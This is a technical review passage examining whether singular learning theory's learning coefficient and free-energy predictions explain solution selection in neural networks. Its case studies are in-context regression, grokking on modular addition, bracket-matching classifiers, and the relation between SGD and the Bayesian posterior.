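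This seriously challenges the explanation by internal model selection. With fixed features, the squared error is a quadratic function of the trained weights, so its minima form a single flat set with one learning coefficient, and there are no separate solutions for the posterior to shift between. Yet Turnbull and Simon trained such networks by SGD and saw the same rise and fall of performance on new tasks. A transformer can learn its own features and may have separate solutions, but passing through ridge regression is not in itself evidence of them.

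Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers with lists of 256 tasks. They varied the lists' kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that reflects how far a distribution departs from the normal one. With ordinary random tasks, the network approached ridge and then memorized. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorization, and removing it entirely kept the network near ridge throughout training. The number of tasks stayed the same, so it can't alone determine when a network leaves ridge. The free-energy formula can explain the delay only if the loss gap or λ changes with the kurtosis in a way that postpones memorization. LLC estimates on these networks could check this.

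Some evidence also suggests that memorizing networks retain part of the general method. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), a small transformer first learned to handle new regression tasks and then memorized its training tasks. Keeping only the directions in parameter space with the highest Fisher information recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks. This fits the view that memorization adds to ridge regression rather than replacing it.

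Raventós and colleagues, however, found high-loss barriers between networks trained on fewer than about 8,000 tasks and a network trained on unlimited tasks, as one would expect if ridge and dMMSE occupy separate regions of parameter space. But those networks came from different training runs. A barrier within a single run, between the point where it comes closest to ridge and the point where it ends, would be better evidence that the network moved from one solution to another.

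## Modular addition, from memorizing to generalizing

Unlike the in-context regression networks, which learned a general method and then stopped using it, networks trained on modular addition memorize first and generalize later. The network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 53, for example, the answer for 30 and 40 is 17, and there are 2,809 possible pairs. The network trains on a fixed share of the pairs, and the rest are used to test whether it has learned to add.

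Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network can get every training pair right early on while doing no better than chance on the test pairs, and that its test accuracy can jump to nearly 100% much later if training continues. They called this grokking.

Researchers have found that, after the jump, such a network arranges the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A sum that passes the top of the circle starts again from zero, which gives the remainder. A typical network uses several circles, each with a different spacing, or frequency.

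*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), tracks the change from memorizing to generalizing in a 48-layer transformer with p = 97. The model's representations of the numbers formed a disordered cloud early in training and later lay on a ring. The researchers also rounded each weight to one of four levels and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce the rounded weights. This estimate dropped sharply as the model began to generalize, so the general solution was simpler by a measure that does not involve the learning coefficient.

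### Comparison with the equal-loss prediction

In grokking, two solutions fit the training data about equally well, and the network ends at the one that seems simpler. This resembles the theory's prediction for solutions with equal loss, but that prediction describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples n grows, and n is fixed in these experiments. The posterior odds between the two solutions are therefore the same throughout training. If they favour the general solution, a Bayesian learner would choose it from the start, without memorizing first. The theory can at most predict where training should end, so the network's initial memorization needs another explanation.

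Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing n with an effective sample size that grows with the number of examples processed, a step they call heuristic. This step is hard to justify when training repeats the same pairs, because the repeats add no new information.

The earlier objection to memorizing solutions also applies here, because a network that fails on the test pairs has no learning coefficient with respect to the population loss. One way around this is to treat the training pairs as the whole distribution. Both solutions then have a loss near zero, and each has a learning coefficient, which an LLC estimate from the training data is meant to measure. The theory then favours the general solution only if its λ on the training pairs is lower.

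### LLC curves in a quadratic network

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this. It is another version of the work behind the quadratic-network formula in the first section. The network has one hidden layer of K neurons. Each neuron has one weight for every possible a and one for every possible b, adds the two weights for the given a and b, and squares the sum. The square contains the product of the two weights, and the network needs such products to add angles because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The loss is half the squared distance between the network's p outputs and a target that is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

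In the main experiments, p was 53, K was 1,024, and the network trained on 40% of the pairs, about 1,124. The baseline used a single random seed. The estimated LLC closely followed the test loss, rising to a peak and then falling as the network generalized. The same pattern appeared with other primes, widths and training settings. To complement the LLC, the researchers tracked the trace of the Hessian, and they interpret a fall in it as the same move towards broader basins.

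The fall in the LLC is better evidence than most of the changes in the two small transformers, where several rises in the LLC only reflected a fall in the loss. In modular addition, the training loss is already close to zero when the LLC falls, and the LLC estimate uses no test pairs, so the fall provides information that comes from neither the training loss nor the test accuracy.

It is less clear what the estimate measures. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and the strength of its spring, so they kept both settings fixed and compared estimates only with one another. The temperature is also a problem. They set nβ to 30, and their formulas allow an estimate of 27,000 for a memorizing network. The perturbation would have to raise the average loss by 900 to produce that estimate, but a network that outputs zero for every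 answer has a loss of only 0.5. An estimate based on such large perturbations would not describe the neighbourhood of a solution.

The size of the weights may also affect the LLC curve. In a quadratic network, changing one weight by a fixed amount alters the output more if the weights it combines with are large. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the true λ, but it can change an estimate that depends this strongly on the term pulling the sampler back towards the trained weights. The networks were trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, so part of the fall in the estimated LLC may reflect shrinking weights rather than a more degenerate solution.

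Cullen and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak in the LLC. They suggest, as an interpretation rather than a derivation, that larger steps keep the network out of high-LLC regions. A simpler possibility is that larger steps take the network along the same path in fewer epochs, which would shrink the average gap without any change in geometry, although this makes the lower peak harder to explain.

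The learning rate can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks with p = 127 on 3,225 pairs, a fifth of the total. The networks learned the general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized the training pairs at 0.005. The posterior was the same at all three learning rates because the data and the model were the same.

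### Do the formulas give the right order?

The estimates cannot determine the absolute values, so the claim that the general solution has a lower λ rests largely on the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive, one for each stage.

The analysis of memorization assumes that the hidden weights stay frozen at their random initial values while the output weights learn. The loss is then quadratic in the output weights, and λ equals p/2 times the number of linearly independent patterns that the hidden neurons produce across all the pairs. Bounds on this number put λ between about 2,783 and 27,136 for p = 53 and K = 1,024.

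In the later stage, all the weights can vary. Each active neuron (one with nonzero output weights) adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, which is 79 for p = 53. If all 1,024 neurons are active, the total is 80,896, about three times the highest value for memorization. By these figures, training would increase λ, the opposite of what the paper claims.

The claimed order holds only if the general solution has far fewer active neurons. At 79 per neuron, it can have at most 343 active neurons for its total to be below the upper bound for memorization, and at most 35 for it to be below the lower bound.

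A squared sum contains a product of one weight for a and one for b, so combinations of neurons can produce a pattern that is nonzero on any single pair and zero on all the others. The possible patterns therefore span all 2,809 dimensions, and 1,024 random neurons almost surely give 1,024 independent patterns. This puts λ for the memorizing solution at its upper bound, 53 × 1,024 / 2 = 27,136, so the relevant limit is 343 active neurons.

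The value of 80,896 can't be right either. The loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs on each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers. At an exact solution, λ can be at most half of that, about 74,439. The late-stage formula assumes the inputs are varied enough that any change in a quadratic function alters its output on at least one of them, which isn't true in modular addition. The formula is still a reasonable guide when few neurons are active.

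An exact general solution can stay within the limit of 343 neurons. For p = 53 there are 26 distinct frequencies, and for each one the network must compute the cosine and sine of the summed angles. That takes four products of a function of a with a function of b. Two squaring neurons can compute one product, since 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², so eight neurons are enough for each frequency and 208 for all 26. Each neuron adds at most 79 to λ, so together they add at most 16,432, well below 27,136.

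That leaves 816 inactive neurons. Cullen and colleagues define an effective width, the number of active neurons, and assume the inactive ones add nothing to λ. But an inactive neuron can add to λ, because a small change to its weights can still alter the output. For example, a network with a single neuron v(wx)² and a target of zero has an excess loss proportional to v²w⁴. Its λ at the origin is 1/4, as in the first section, while the effective-width formula gives zero. By a scaling argument, each inactive neuron in the p = 53 network can raise λ by at most about 26. With 816 of them, the upper bound on λ rises to nearly 38,000, which is too high to guarantee that the general solution is simpler. The true value may be much lower, but the effective-width formula doesn't establish that.

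The two formulas also describe different problems. One lets only the output weights vary, while the other lets all the weights vary, and freezing weights can lower λ but cannot raise it. The memorizing formula also assumes that the network fits every pair, including the test pairs, so it doesn't describe a network that fails the test.

A fairer comparison lets all the weights vary for both solutions and measures the loss only on the 1,124 training pairs. Fitting 53 outputs on each pair imposes about 59,600 conditions. A memorizing network in general position has enough weights to make these conditions independent, so its λ is half that number, about 29,800. The generalizing solution has a lower λ if it has fewer than about 377 active neurons, again ignoring any contribution from the inactive ones.

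In this comparison, the complexity of memorizing grows by 26.5 with each training pair, while the general solution's complexity depends on its number of neurons. The two are equal at about three training pairs per active neuron, so a general solution with 208 active neurons would be simpler than memorizing above roughly 620 pairs, or 22% of the table. A Bayesian switch from memorizing to generalizing requires this kind of growth in complexity, which could also explain why small training sets lead to memorization. It doesn't explain a delay during training on one fixed set.

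### The effect of width

Evidence from Cullen and colleagues suggests that trained networks may have too many active neurons. For a given p, the final estimated LLC rose in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized. They conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare neurons added. If the number of active neurons also grows with width, it could easily exceed 343 at K = 1,024. The rise in estimated LLC therefore weakens effective width as an explanation for how a wide network can have a low λ.

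The LLC grows linearly with both width and p, which Cullen and colleagues present as confirmation of their formulas. This growth agrees with the late-stage formula, K(3p − 1)/2, but the memorizing value, pK/2, and the total number of weights, 3pK, are also linear in both. Linear growth therefore can't show which solution the network has reached, or even that the LLC estimate reflects more than the number of weights.

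By contrast, an older experiment found that width had little effect on the estimated learning coefficient, λ. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated λ for several sizes of a different one-layer network, using primes up to 53. The largest network had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimate was only slightly higher. At p = 53, the trained networks used between four and seven circles, and their estimates were within about 10% of one another. One would expect this if λ measured the complexity of the algorithm and did not count redundant copies of it. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, so it is hard to tell which result is typical.

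For networks that generalized, Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimate grew almost exactly linearly with p, at about 8p, which is twice their theoretical minimum of 4p for this design. They suggest the difference may arise because the solutions near the trained network all use at least two circles.

To measure memorization, they replaced addition with a random table of answers in which the order of the two numbers didn't matter. A network can only learn such a table by storing it. The estimate grew with the square of p, and for p up to 25 it was close to 0.8p² plus a constant. They trained on 80% of the pairs, so the estimate grew by about one for each training pair.

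The two sets of results overlap only at p = 23 to 25. At p = 23, ignoring the constant, the fits give about 184 for addition and 423 for the random table. The fits would cross at p = 10, so memorizing might be the simpler solution for very small tables, as it was for in-context regression with short task lists. The random table is a separate task, so the experiment doesn't compare two solutions to the same data. But a network that only stores answers doesn't use the pattern in an addition table, so memorizing either table should require similar complexity.

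These measurements give the best support for the claimed order because they show different growth rates for the two kinds of solution, instead of a single line that both formulas fit. Their main weakness is the range of p, since above p = 25 the memorizing networks no longer reached a loss near zero and the quadratic fit got worse.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the LLC estimate during training. A checkpoint partway through training is usually not a minimum, so they restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient to keep it from moving toward lower loss. They report that the estimate reflected the change from memorizing to generalizing. A reader objected that the curve had no clear feature where generalization began, and that the falling training loss could explain why the estimate rose. The objection seems fair for those curves, but it applies less to later ones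 from Cullen and colleagues, in which the LLC falls while the training loss barely changes.

### An estimate of when the switch happens

Zhang and colleagues use the free energy to estimate a critical sample size for the switch in their own simplified model, the Singular Feature Machine. The model has one weight for each pair of frequencies, one for a and one for b. Memorizing uses the whole p × p grid of weights, while addition needs only the p weights on the diagonal, where the two frequencies match. They use half the number of nonzero weights as a stand-in for λ, which for p = 97 gives 4,704.5 for memorizing and 48.5 for addition.

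They assign the memorizing solution a loss of zero and the general solution a small remaining error ε, which they attribute to incomplete optimization. Setting the two free energies equal gives

n / log n = β(p² − p) / ε,

where β is the strength of the penalty on each nonzero weight. With β = 1/2, p = 97 and an invented ε of 0.1, the critical n is about 621,000.

The equation implies that the model generalizes below this point and memorizes above it, the reverse of what the paper says. The general solution's error term, nε, eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so more data favour the memorizing solution. The paper makes the same mistake about the threshold for deleting weak weights. The model removes every weight smaller than √(2β log n / n). With β = 1/2, this threshold falls from 0.21 at 100 examples to 0.03 at 10,000, but the paper describes it as rising as data accumulate.

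The general solution can still replace the memorizing one if ε shrinks to zero during training, but progress in optimization then causes the switch, and the critical sample size is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues offer the model as a source of hypotheses and say that its abrupt transition comes from the penalty they built in. They don't claim to have proved anything about transformers trained by SGD.

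Lakkapragada tested a different hypothesis, borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates, that the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained with p = 53, only 168 grokked. The trend was in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference between their energies. Nobody has a good method for measuring such a barrier in a network's parameter space, and Lakkapragada leaves that to future work.

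### Volume measured directly

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) compares the volumes of the two kinds of solution without estimating λ. It reports that generalizing states fill a much larger part of parameter space than memorizing ones, but that networks trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that includes weight decay, stayed in the memorizing region for a long time. The paper compares this to glass, which relaxes very slowly towards equilibrium. If that is right, the posterior favours the general solution throughout, and grokking is delayed because training takes a long time to reach it.

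*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found the opposite around individual trained networks. Extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose greatly and the surrounding basin shrank in volume. The paper concludes that training reaches the larger, memorizing basins first because they are easier to find, and only later reaches a smaller basin that generalizes.

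The two results may be compatible, since there could be many small generalizing basins with a large total volume. Neither contradicts a low λ for the general solution, because a basin with a lower λ can still have less volume at a given tolerance. But the second result fits poorly with the usual summary of the theory, in which networks generalize by moving into wider basins.

### Weight decay as the explanation

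The main competing explanation relies on weight decay and does not use the learning coefficient. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, training with weak weight decay has two phases. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. It then moves among solutions that fit equally well, reducing the sum of its squared weights over a timescale inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. If the generalizing solution has smaller weights than the memorizing one, test accuracy improves long after the training loss has reached zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows this in a linear model that learns to add three numbers. From every starting point, the model first reached weights with zero training loss, then moved directly towards the smallest such weights, which are close to (1, 1,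 1) and add the numbers correctly.

Unlike the free-energy formula, this account explains the delay, and experiments on modular arithmetic support it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) reports grokking in all of its regularized networks and in none of its unregularized ones. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) summarizes a related explanation for the role of training set size, in which the general circuit becomes more efficient than memorization above a critical number of examples.

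The two explanations are hard to separate in the quadratic network because weight decay itself favours solutions with few active neurons. A neuron's output scales with the cube of its weights, so splitting that output equally among eight identical neurons halves each weight but doubles the sum of the squared weights. By the effective-width formula, having fewer active neurons also lowers λ, so both explanations predict a falling LLC.

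Changing the strength of the weight decay would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the drift towards smaller weights causes the delay, halving the decay should roughly double it. If SGD noise produces a preference for low λ, that preference should persist without weight decay, and also when the total size of the weights is held constant. The most informative test would be a task in which the solution with the smallest weights has a higher λ than another solution with the same training loss. The solution the network finally learns would then show whether weight size or λ matters more.

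Even grokking without weight decay would not establish the Bayesian account. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a small model whose input contains one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. The model quickly uses the irrelevant features to fit most of the training labels, and learns the reliable one slowly because its signal is weak. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, it grokked without weight decay, while too much decay prevented it from reaching 95% test accuracy. When there are more examples than irrelevant features, only one function minimizes the training loss, so the delay can't come from a choice between solutions with equal loss.

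## Bracket matching, with two rules that fit the same data

Most of the experiments so far compared LLC estimates with whatever solution training produced. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead changed the training data to shift the LLCs of two competing solutions, then trained new networks to see which solution they learned. The networks classify strings of brackets, a task that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* so that two different rules fit every training example.

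### The task and the split

The height at any point in a string, reading from left to right, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The nesting rule requires the height to end at zero and never drop below it. The equal-count rule only requires the height to end at zero. So `(())` satisfies both rules, `()))` satisfies neither, and `())(` satisfies only the equal-count rule.

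The training set had 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so the labels fit both rules equally well. Li and colleagues held out strings like `())(`, which satisfy only the equal-count rule, for testing. A network that has learned nesting rejects all of these strings, and one that has learned equal-count accepts them all. Accuracy on them, scored by the nesting rule, therefore ranges from 0 for equal-count to 1 for nesting.

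Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers. All classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but their classifications of the withheld strings varied widely.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every withheld string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

No one-layer network learned nesting. Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a third rule on the withheld strings: they accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, which gives an accuracy of about 0.55. This rule fails on half of the false training strings, so these networks must have used something else on ordinary input. All eighteen were trained without weight decay.

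Many of the deeper networks did not clearly follow either rule. Only three of the 270 rejected every withheld string, and only 53% reached a stable accuracy below 0.2 or above 0.8. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Changing only the random initial weights, or only the random order of the training examples, also moved accuracy on the withheld strings, often by 10 percentage points or more and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The posterior doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so it can't explain the variation caused by changing that order.

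### Choosing data by susceptibility

Wang and Murfet assume that both rules reach zero training loss. The equal-loss prediction is then that the posterior favours the rule with the lower λ. Raising the λ of the unwanted rule should therefore make networks more likely to learn the other one.

To find training strings that would do this, they used susceptibilities, a concept borrowed from physics, where a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small increase in the weight of one training string x, and the response is a change in the posterior around a trained network w\*. The susceptibility is

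χₓ = −Cov( L(w) − L(w\*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w) ),

where ℓₓ(w) is the loss on string x, and the covariance is over parameter settings that SGLD samples near w\*. Giving x more weight makes the posterior avoid settings that do badly on x compared with other strings. If those settings tend to have a low average loss, avoiding them raises the expected average loss, and χₓ is positive. The LLC estimate is nβ times that expected rise in loss, so Wang and Murfet read a positive χₓ as a sign that more copies of x would raise the LLC.

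Each string has one susceptibility at a nesting solution and another at an equal-count solution. Wang and Murfet calculated the smallest reweighting of the data that would lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the equal-count solution by the same amount. If the two lists of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size, the change in each string's weight is proportional to the difference between that string's two susceptibilities, χₓ(equal-count) − χₓ(nesting).

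They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. To represent nesting they averaged over the three networks with the highest accuracy on withheld strings, about 0.91, and to represent equal-count over the three with the lowest, at most 0.11. Two kinds of false string had large gaps:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. They had high susceptibility at the nesting solution.
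- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and spend at least as much of their length below height zero as above it, as in `))()()`. They had high susceptibility at the equal-count solution.

Wang and Murfet built two new training sets rather than applying the calculated weights directly. They wrote a procedure for generating each kind of string, kept all the true strings and replaced many of the false ones. Almost nested strings went from roughly 0.25% of the data to 18%, and almost equal strings from about 2% to 36%. These changes are very large, whereas the method's mathematics assumes infinitesimal ones.

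### What the new data did

To check the effect on complexity, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on each dataset. They then trained 100 new networks per dataset, combining ten initializations with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | large rise for nesting, almost none for equal-count | 0.004 |
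| With almost equal strings | fall for both, much larger for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned equal-count, as planned. The almost equal strings also moved networks towards nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to raise the LLC of equal-count, but the LLC of nesting fell instead. They suggest that the linear approximation may not hold for such a large change in the data.

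The two example strings suggest why the second prediction failed. Both have two opening and four closing brackets, so they should be equally hard for a network that only counts. But the height is below zero at only the last two positions of `(())))`, and at all six positions of `))()()`. The two kinds of string differ mainly in how easily a nesting rule can reject them, which fits the pattern of LLC changes on both datasets.

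In their discussion, Wang and Murfet compare each solution's LLC across datasets but don't say which rule has the lower LLC on the original data. If the theory is right, it should be equal-count, since most networks trained on that data learned that rule. The difference would also have to be tiny. If the mean accuracy of 0.310 is roughly the share of networks that learned nesting, the log-odds for equal-count are about 0.8, which with 200,000 examples corresponds to a difference in λ of only 0.07. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1, so almost every network would learn the same rule unless the constant terms cancelled the difference. The intervention therefore tests whether changes in the LLC predict changes in the outcome, which is a weaker claim than that the LLC determines the outcome.

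### Did the learning coefficient itself change?

Susceptibility measures how the average loss on the original data changes as the posterior shifts. The LLC on the new data uses the new loss, so susceptibility is not quite the rate at which the LLC changes. For example, if a model has a single parameter with loss w², and reweighting the data changes the loss to 1.1w², the posterior narrows and nβ times the expected original loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. The susceptibility is therefore negative, even though the learning coefficient is 1/2 for both losses. Susceptibility omits the change in the loss itself, which could account for some of the failed prediction, even for small changes in the data.

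The same reasoning raises a problem for the whole experiment. Both kinds of string already occur in the original distribution, so the new datasets only change how often they appear. If a solution fits every string exactly, as Wang and Murfet's argument assumes, then changing these frequencies by bounded factors multiplies the excess loss near the solution by a factor between two positive constants. The exponent λ therefore stays the same, so neither rule became simpler or more complex by the theory's definition.

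The *estimates* can still change, because at a finite temperature they miss patterns that have too small an effect on the loss. At Wang and Murfet's setting of nβ = 100, the estimate could easily miss almost nested strings when they make up 0.25% of the data but not when they make up 18%, so the estimated LLC of nesting would be higher at 18%.

A Bayesian explanation is still possible, but it would have to rely on the constant term in the free energy. Suppose twenty directions in parameter space affect the loss only on almost nested strings, and do so quadratically. Making those strings 70 times as common then adds 10 log 70, or about 42, to the free energy of nesting without changing λ. That increase would be more than enough to eliminate nesting.

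The loss term could matter just as much. With 200,000 examples, a gap of 3 in λ changes the log-odds by about 37, and a loss gap of just 0.00018 would cancel that. Accuracy above 99% is far too coarse a measure to rule out such a small loss gap. The networks used to represent the nesting rule rejected only about 91% of the withheld strings, so they implemented the rule imperfectly and may have been slightly worse on almost nested strings. If their loss on those strings were 0.01 higher than that of the equal-count networks, the log-odds penalty would be 5 on the original data and 366 on the new data. The posterior would then move to the equal-count solution because it fits better, and the prediction that assumes equal loss would not apply.

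### Explanations through learning

The added examples also change the gradients from the first training step, which may be the simplest explanation. In a typical random false string, the height is below zero at many positions, so a network can make early progress by detecting negative heights. Almost nested strings make that cue much less useful, while almost equal strings keep it useful but have two counts that differ by as little as possible for a false string. We could have guessed the direction of both results from these effects without estimating λ.

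The timing that Li and colleagues observed also fits. Networks could settle on equal-count as soon as they had learned the ordinary strings, while those that settled on nesting often did so long afterwards. If the extra strings help a network learn to count accurately sooner, the loss may fall close to zero before nesting develops, leaving little gradient to change the solution.

Learning speed is a concern because choosing data by susceptibility can change it, even in an experiment that isn't about competing solutions. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that sparsely occupied grids would be the most useful for learning about such paths. When they retrained the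 network with more of those grids, it learned to produce connected paths faster, and with more of the densely occupied ones it learned more slowly.

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment has the same ambiguity. They returned to the small language model whose induction circuit forms in stage LM4 and changed the weight of tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads hardly formed at weight zero. At weight four they formed earlier, and a network often had three of them instead of the one or two in unmodified runs. This shows that susceptibilities can be used to find the data a circuit depends on. But almost any theory of learning would predict that a circuit won't form if the examples it helps predict are removed.

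Part of the rise to 0.497 could also come from a shortcut, which is to reject any string that begins with a closing bracket. If the recipe for almost equal strings is taken literally, its condition applies at every position, so all of these strings begin with a closing bracket. The shortcut would then correctly reject more than a third of the new training set. It scores about 0.55 on the withheld strings. Li and colleagues found it only in one-layer networks, which counts against this explanation, but they did not train on data that favored it so strongly. Splitting the results by first bracket would show whether the networks use this shortcut. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids classification on bracket tasks because it is hard to design false examples that rule out shortcuts.

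### Experiments that would separate them

The experiment lacks a neutral comparison. In the new datasets, two or four copies of each generated string replaced between a third and two-thirds of the original false strings, so the datasets also contained fewer distinct false strings. Training on a set with the same number of duplicates, chosen at random, would show how much of the effect comes from duplication.

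A second comparison would choose strings by a simple feature, such as the number of positions below height zero. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, made a similar comparison on a much larger system, a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a language model's answers. They used susceptibilities to reweight about 74,500 training pairs so that the model would stop favouring long and heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test questions where style pointed to the wrong answer. Reweighting by length alone did far worse, so the susceptibilities carried information that length did not. However, they targeted losses on a benchmark, so this success is no evidence about λ.

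Changing when the added strings appear would test the role of early learning. Every network would see the same strings overall, but some would see most of the added ones near the start of training and others near the end. The posterior for the pooled data is identical in both cases, so a difference in the outcome would have to come from the training process. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports a similar effect of timing for weight decay. Its four-layer transformers scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on unfamiliar inputs when weight decay acted only in the middle of training, and about 0.10 when it acted only at the start or not at all.

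The most informative experiment would separate the effect of learning speed from that of the LLC. To measure how quickly networks learn each rule, researchers could add withheld strings to the training data, labelled false so that only nesting fits, of the two rules, or true so that only equal-count does. They could time new networks in each case, with and without a given set of extra strings. They could then look for extra strings that raise the estimated LLC of nesting but make nesting faster to learn, while keeping the losses of the two solutions equal to within about 0.0001. Selection by LLC would be the better explanation if networks trained on the ambiguous data plus those strings moved towards equal-count, and learning speed would be if they moved towards nesting.

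## Does stochastic gradient descent follow the Bayesian prediction?

The free-energy formula describes the posterior, but every network in the five cases was trained with SGD or a variant of it. Whether gradient descent selects solutions the way the posterior does is a central open question, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians. Several theories connect gradient descent to the posterior, but real training only partly meets their conditions.

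### How training differs from inference

In the formula, n is the number of independent examples, not training steps, so taking more steps on the same data doesn't change the posterior. Even when every step uses new data, the posterior weighs all the examples equally, while each example affects SGD only through the step that used it.

SGD also starts from one random point and moves through parameter space in small steps. The posterior gives probability to every region, however hard it is to reach from that point, but SGD needs an unlikely run of noise in the right direction to cross a ridge of high loss.

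The noise is also uneven. It comes from differences between batches, so it is zero in any direction that changes no example's loss, such as those given by the three free parameters of the autoencoder's pentagon. A posterior sampler adds noise to every parameter, so it would explore these directions too.

Finally, SGD ends at a single parameter setting, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior. Watanabe proved that the expected excess loss of this averaged prediction approaches λ/n when the model can represent the true distribution. In a regular model with 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the averaged prediction has an expected excess loss of about 0.005, and a single draw from the posterior has about 0.01. Even a perfect posterior sampler that returned one network would therefore have an expected excess loss above λ/n.

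### SGD as a sampler near one minimum

The argument linking SGD to the Bayesian posterior starts from the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it equally in all directions. In the long run, the particle's probability density at w is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w)/T), where the temperature T reflects the strength of the kicks. If the loss includes a term for the prior, this is the posterior at T = 1. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that SGD would follow this equation if its noise were equally strong in all directions and had the same covariance everywhere.

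The temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size, so it would rarely be exactly 1. A higher temperature gives accuracy less weight relative to complexity. At T = 2, the autoencoder's 1,000 examples would count as 500, which is enough to move most of the posterior from the hexagon back to the pentagon.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, allowed the noise to differ between directions. They assumed that it is Gaussian with a constant covariance C, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction. SGD with a fixed step size then settles into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

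ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C,

where A is the Hessian, ε the step size and S the batch size. With N examples, the posterior has covariance A⁻¹/N.

Suppose that A and C are diagonal and the noise variance is 1 in one direction and 9 in the other. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, Mandt and colleagues' formula gives 0.004 as the best step size. The cloud's variance is then a fifth of the posterior's in the first direction and 1.8 times the posterior's in the second. No single step size makes the variances match in both directions. Matching them exactly requires multiplying each step by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C, which ordinary training does not do.

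These predictions fitted SGD well on linear and logistic regression. However, the analysis assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum. Such a minimum is regular, with λ = d/2, so the analysis excludes the singular solutions of neural networks. It also describes only the distribution of SGD's iterates around one minimum. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so SGD may never sample other minima.

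### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the outcomes of SGD directly with the posterior. In their main experiment, they trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers, to separate odd from even handwritten digits. Each network trained on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted how often each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists of answers appeared.

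For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that describes networks with infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each list usually agreed within a factor of 10. SGD made 1.88 errors per 100 test images on average, and the Gaussian process made 1.61. Other architectures, datasets and optimizers gave similar results, with small differences that depended on the training settings.

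This agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a list is close to a product of 100 separate error rates. SGD and the posterior will therefore give lists similar probabilities if the same images are hard for both. Agreement is still not automatic, since the lists produced by the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent in very wide networks, covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

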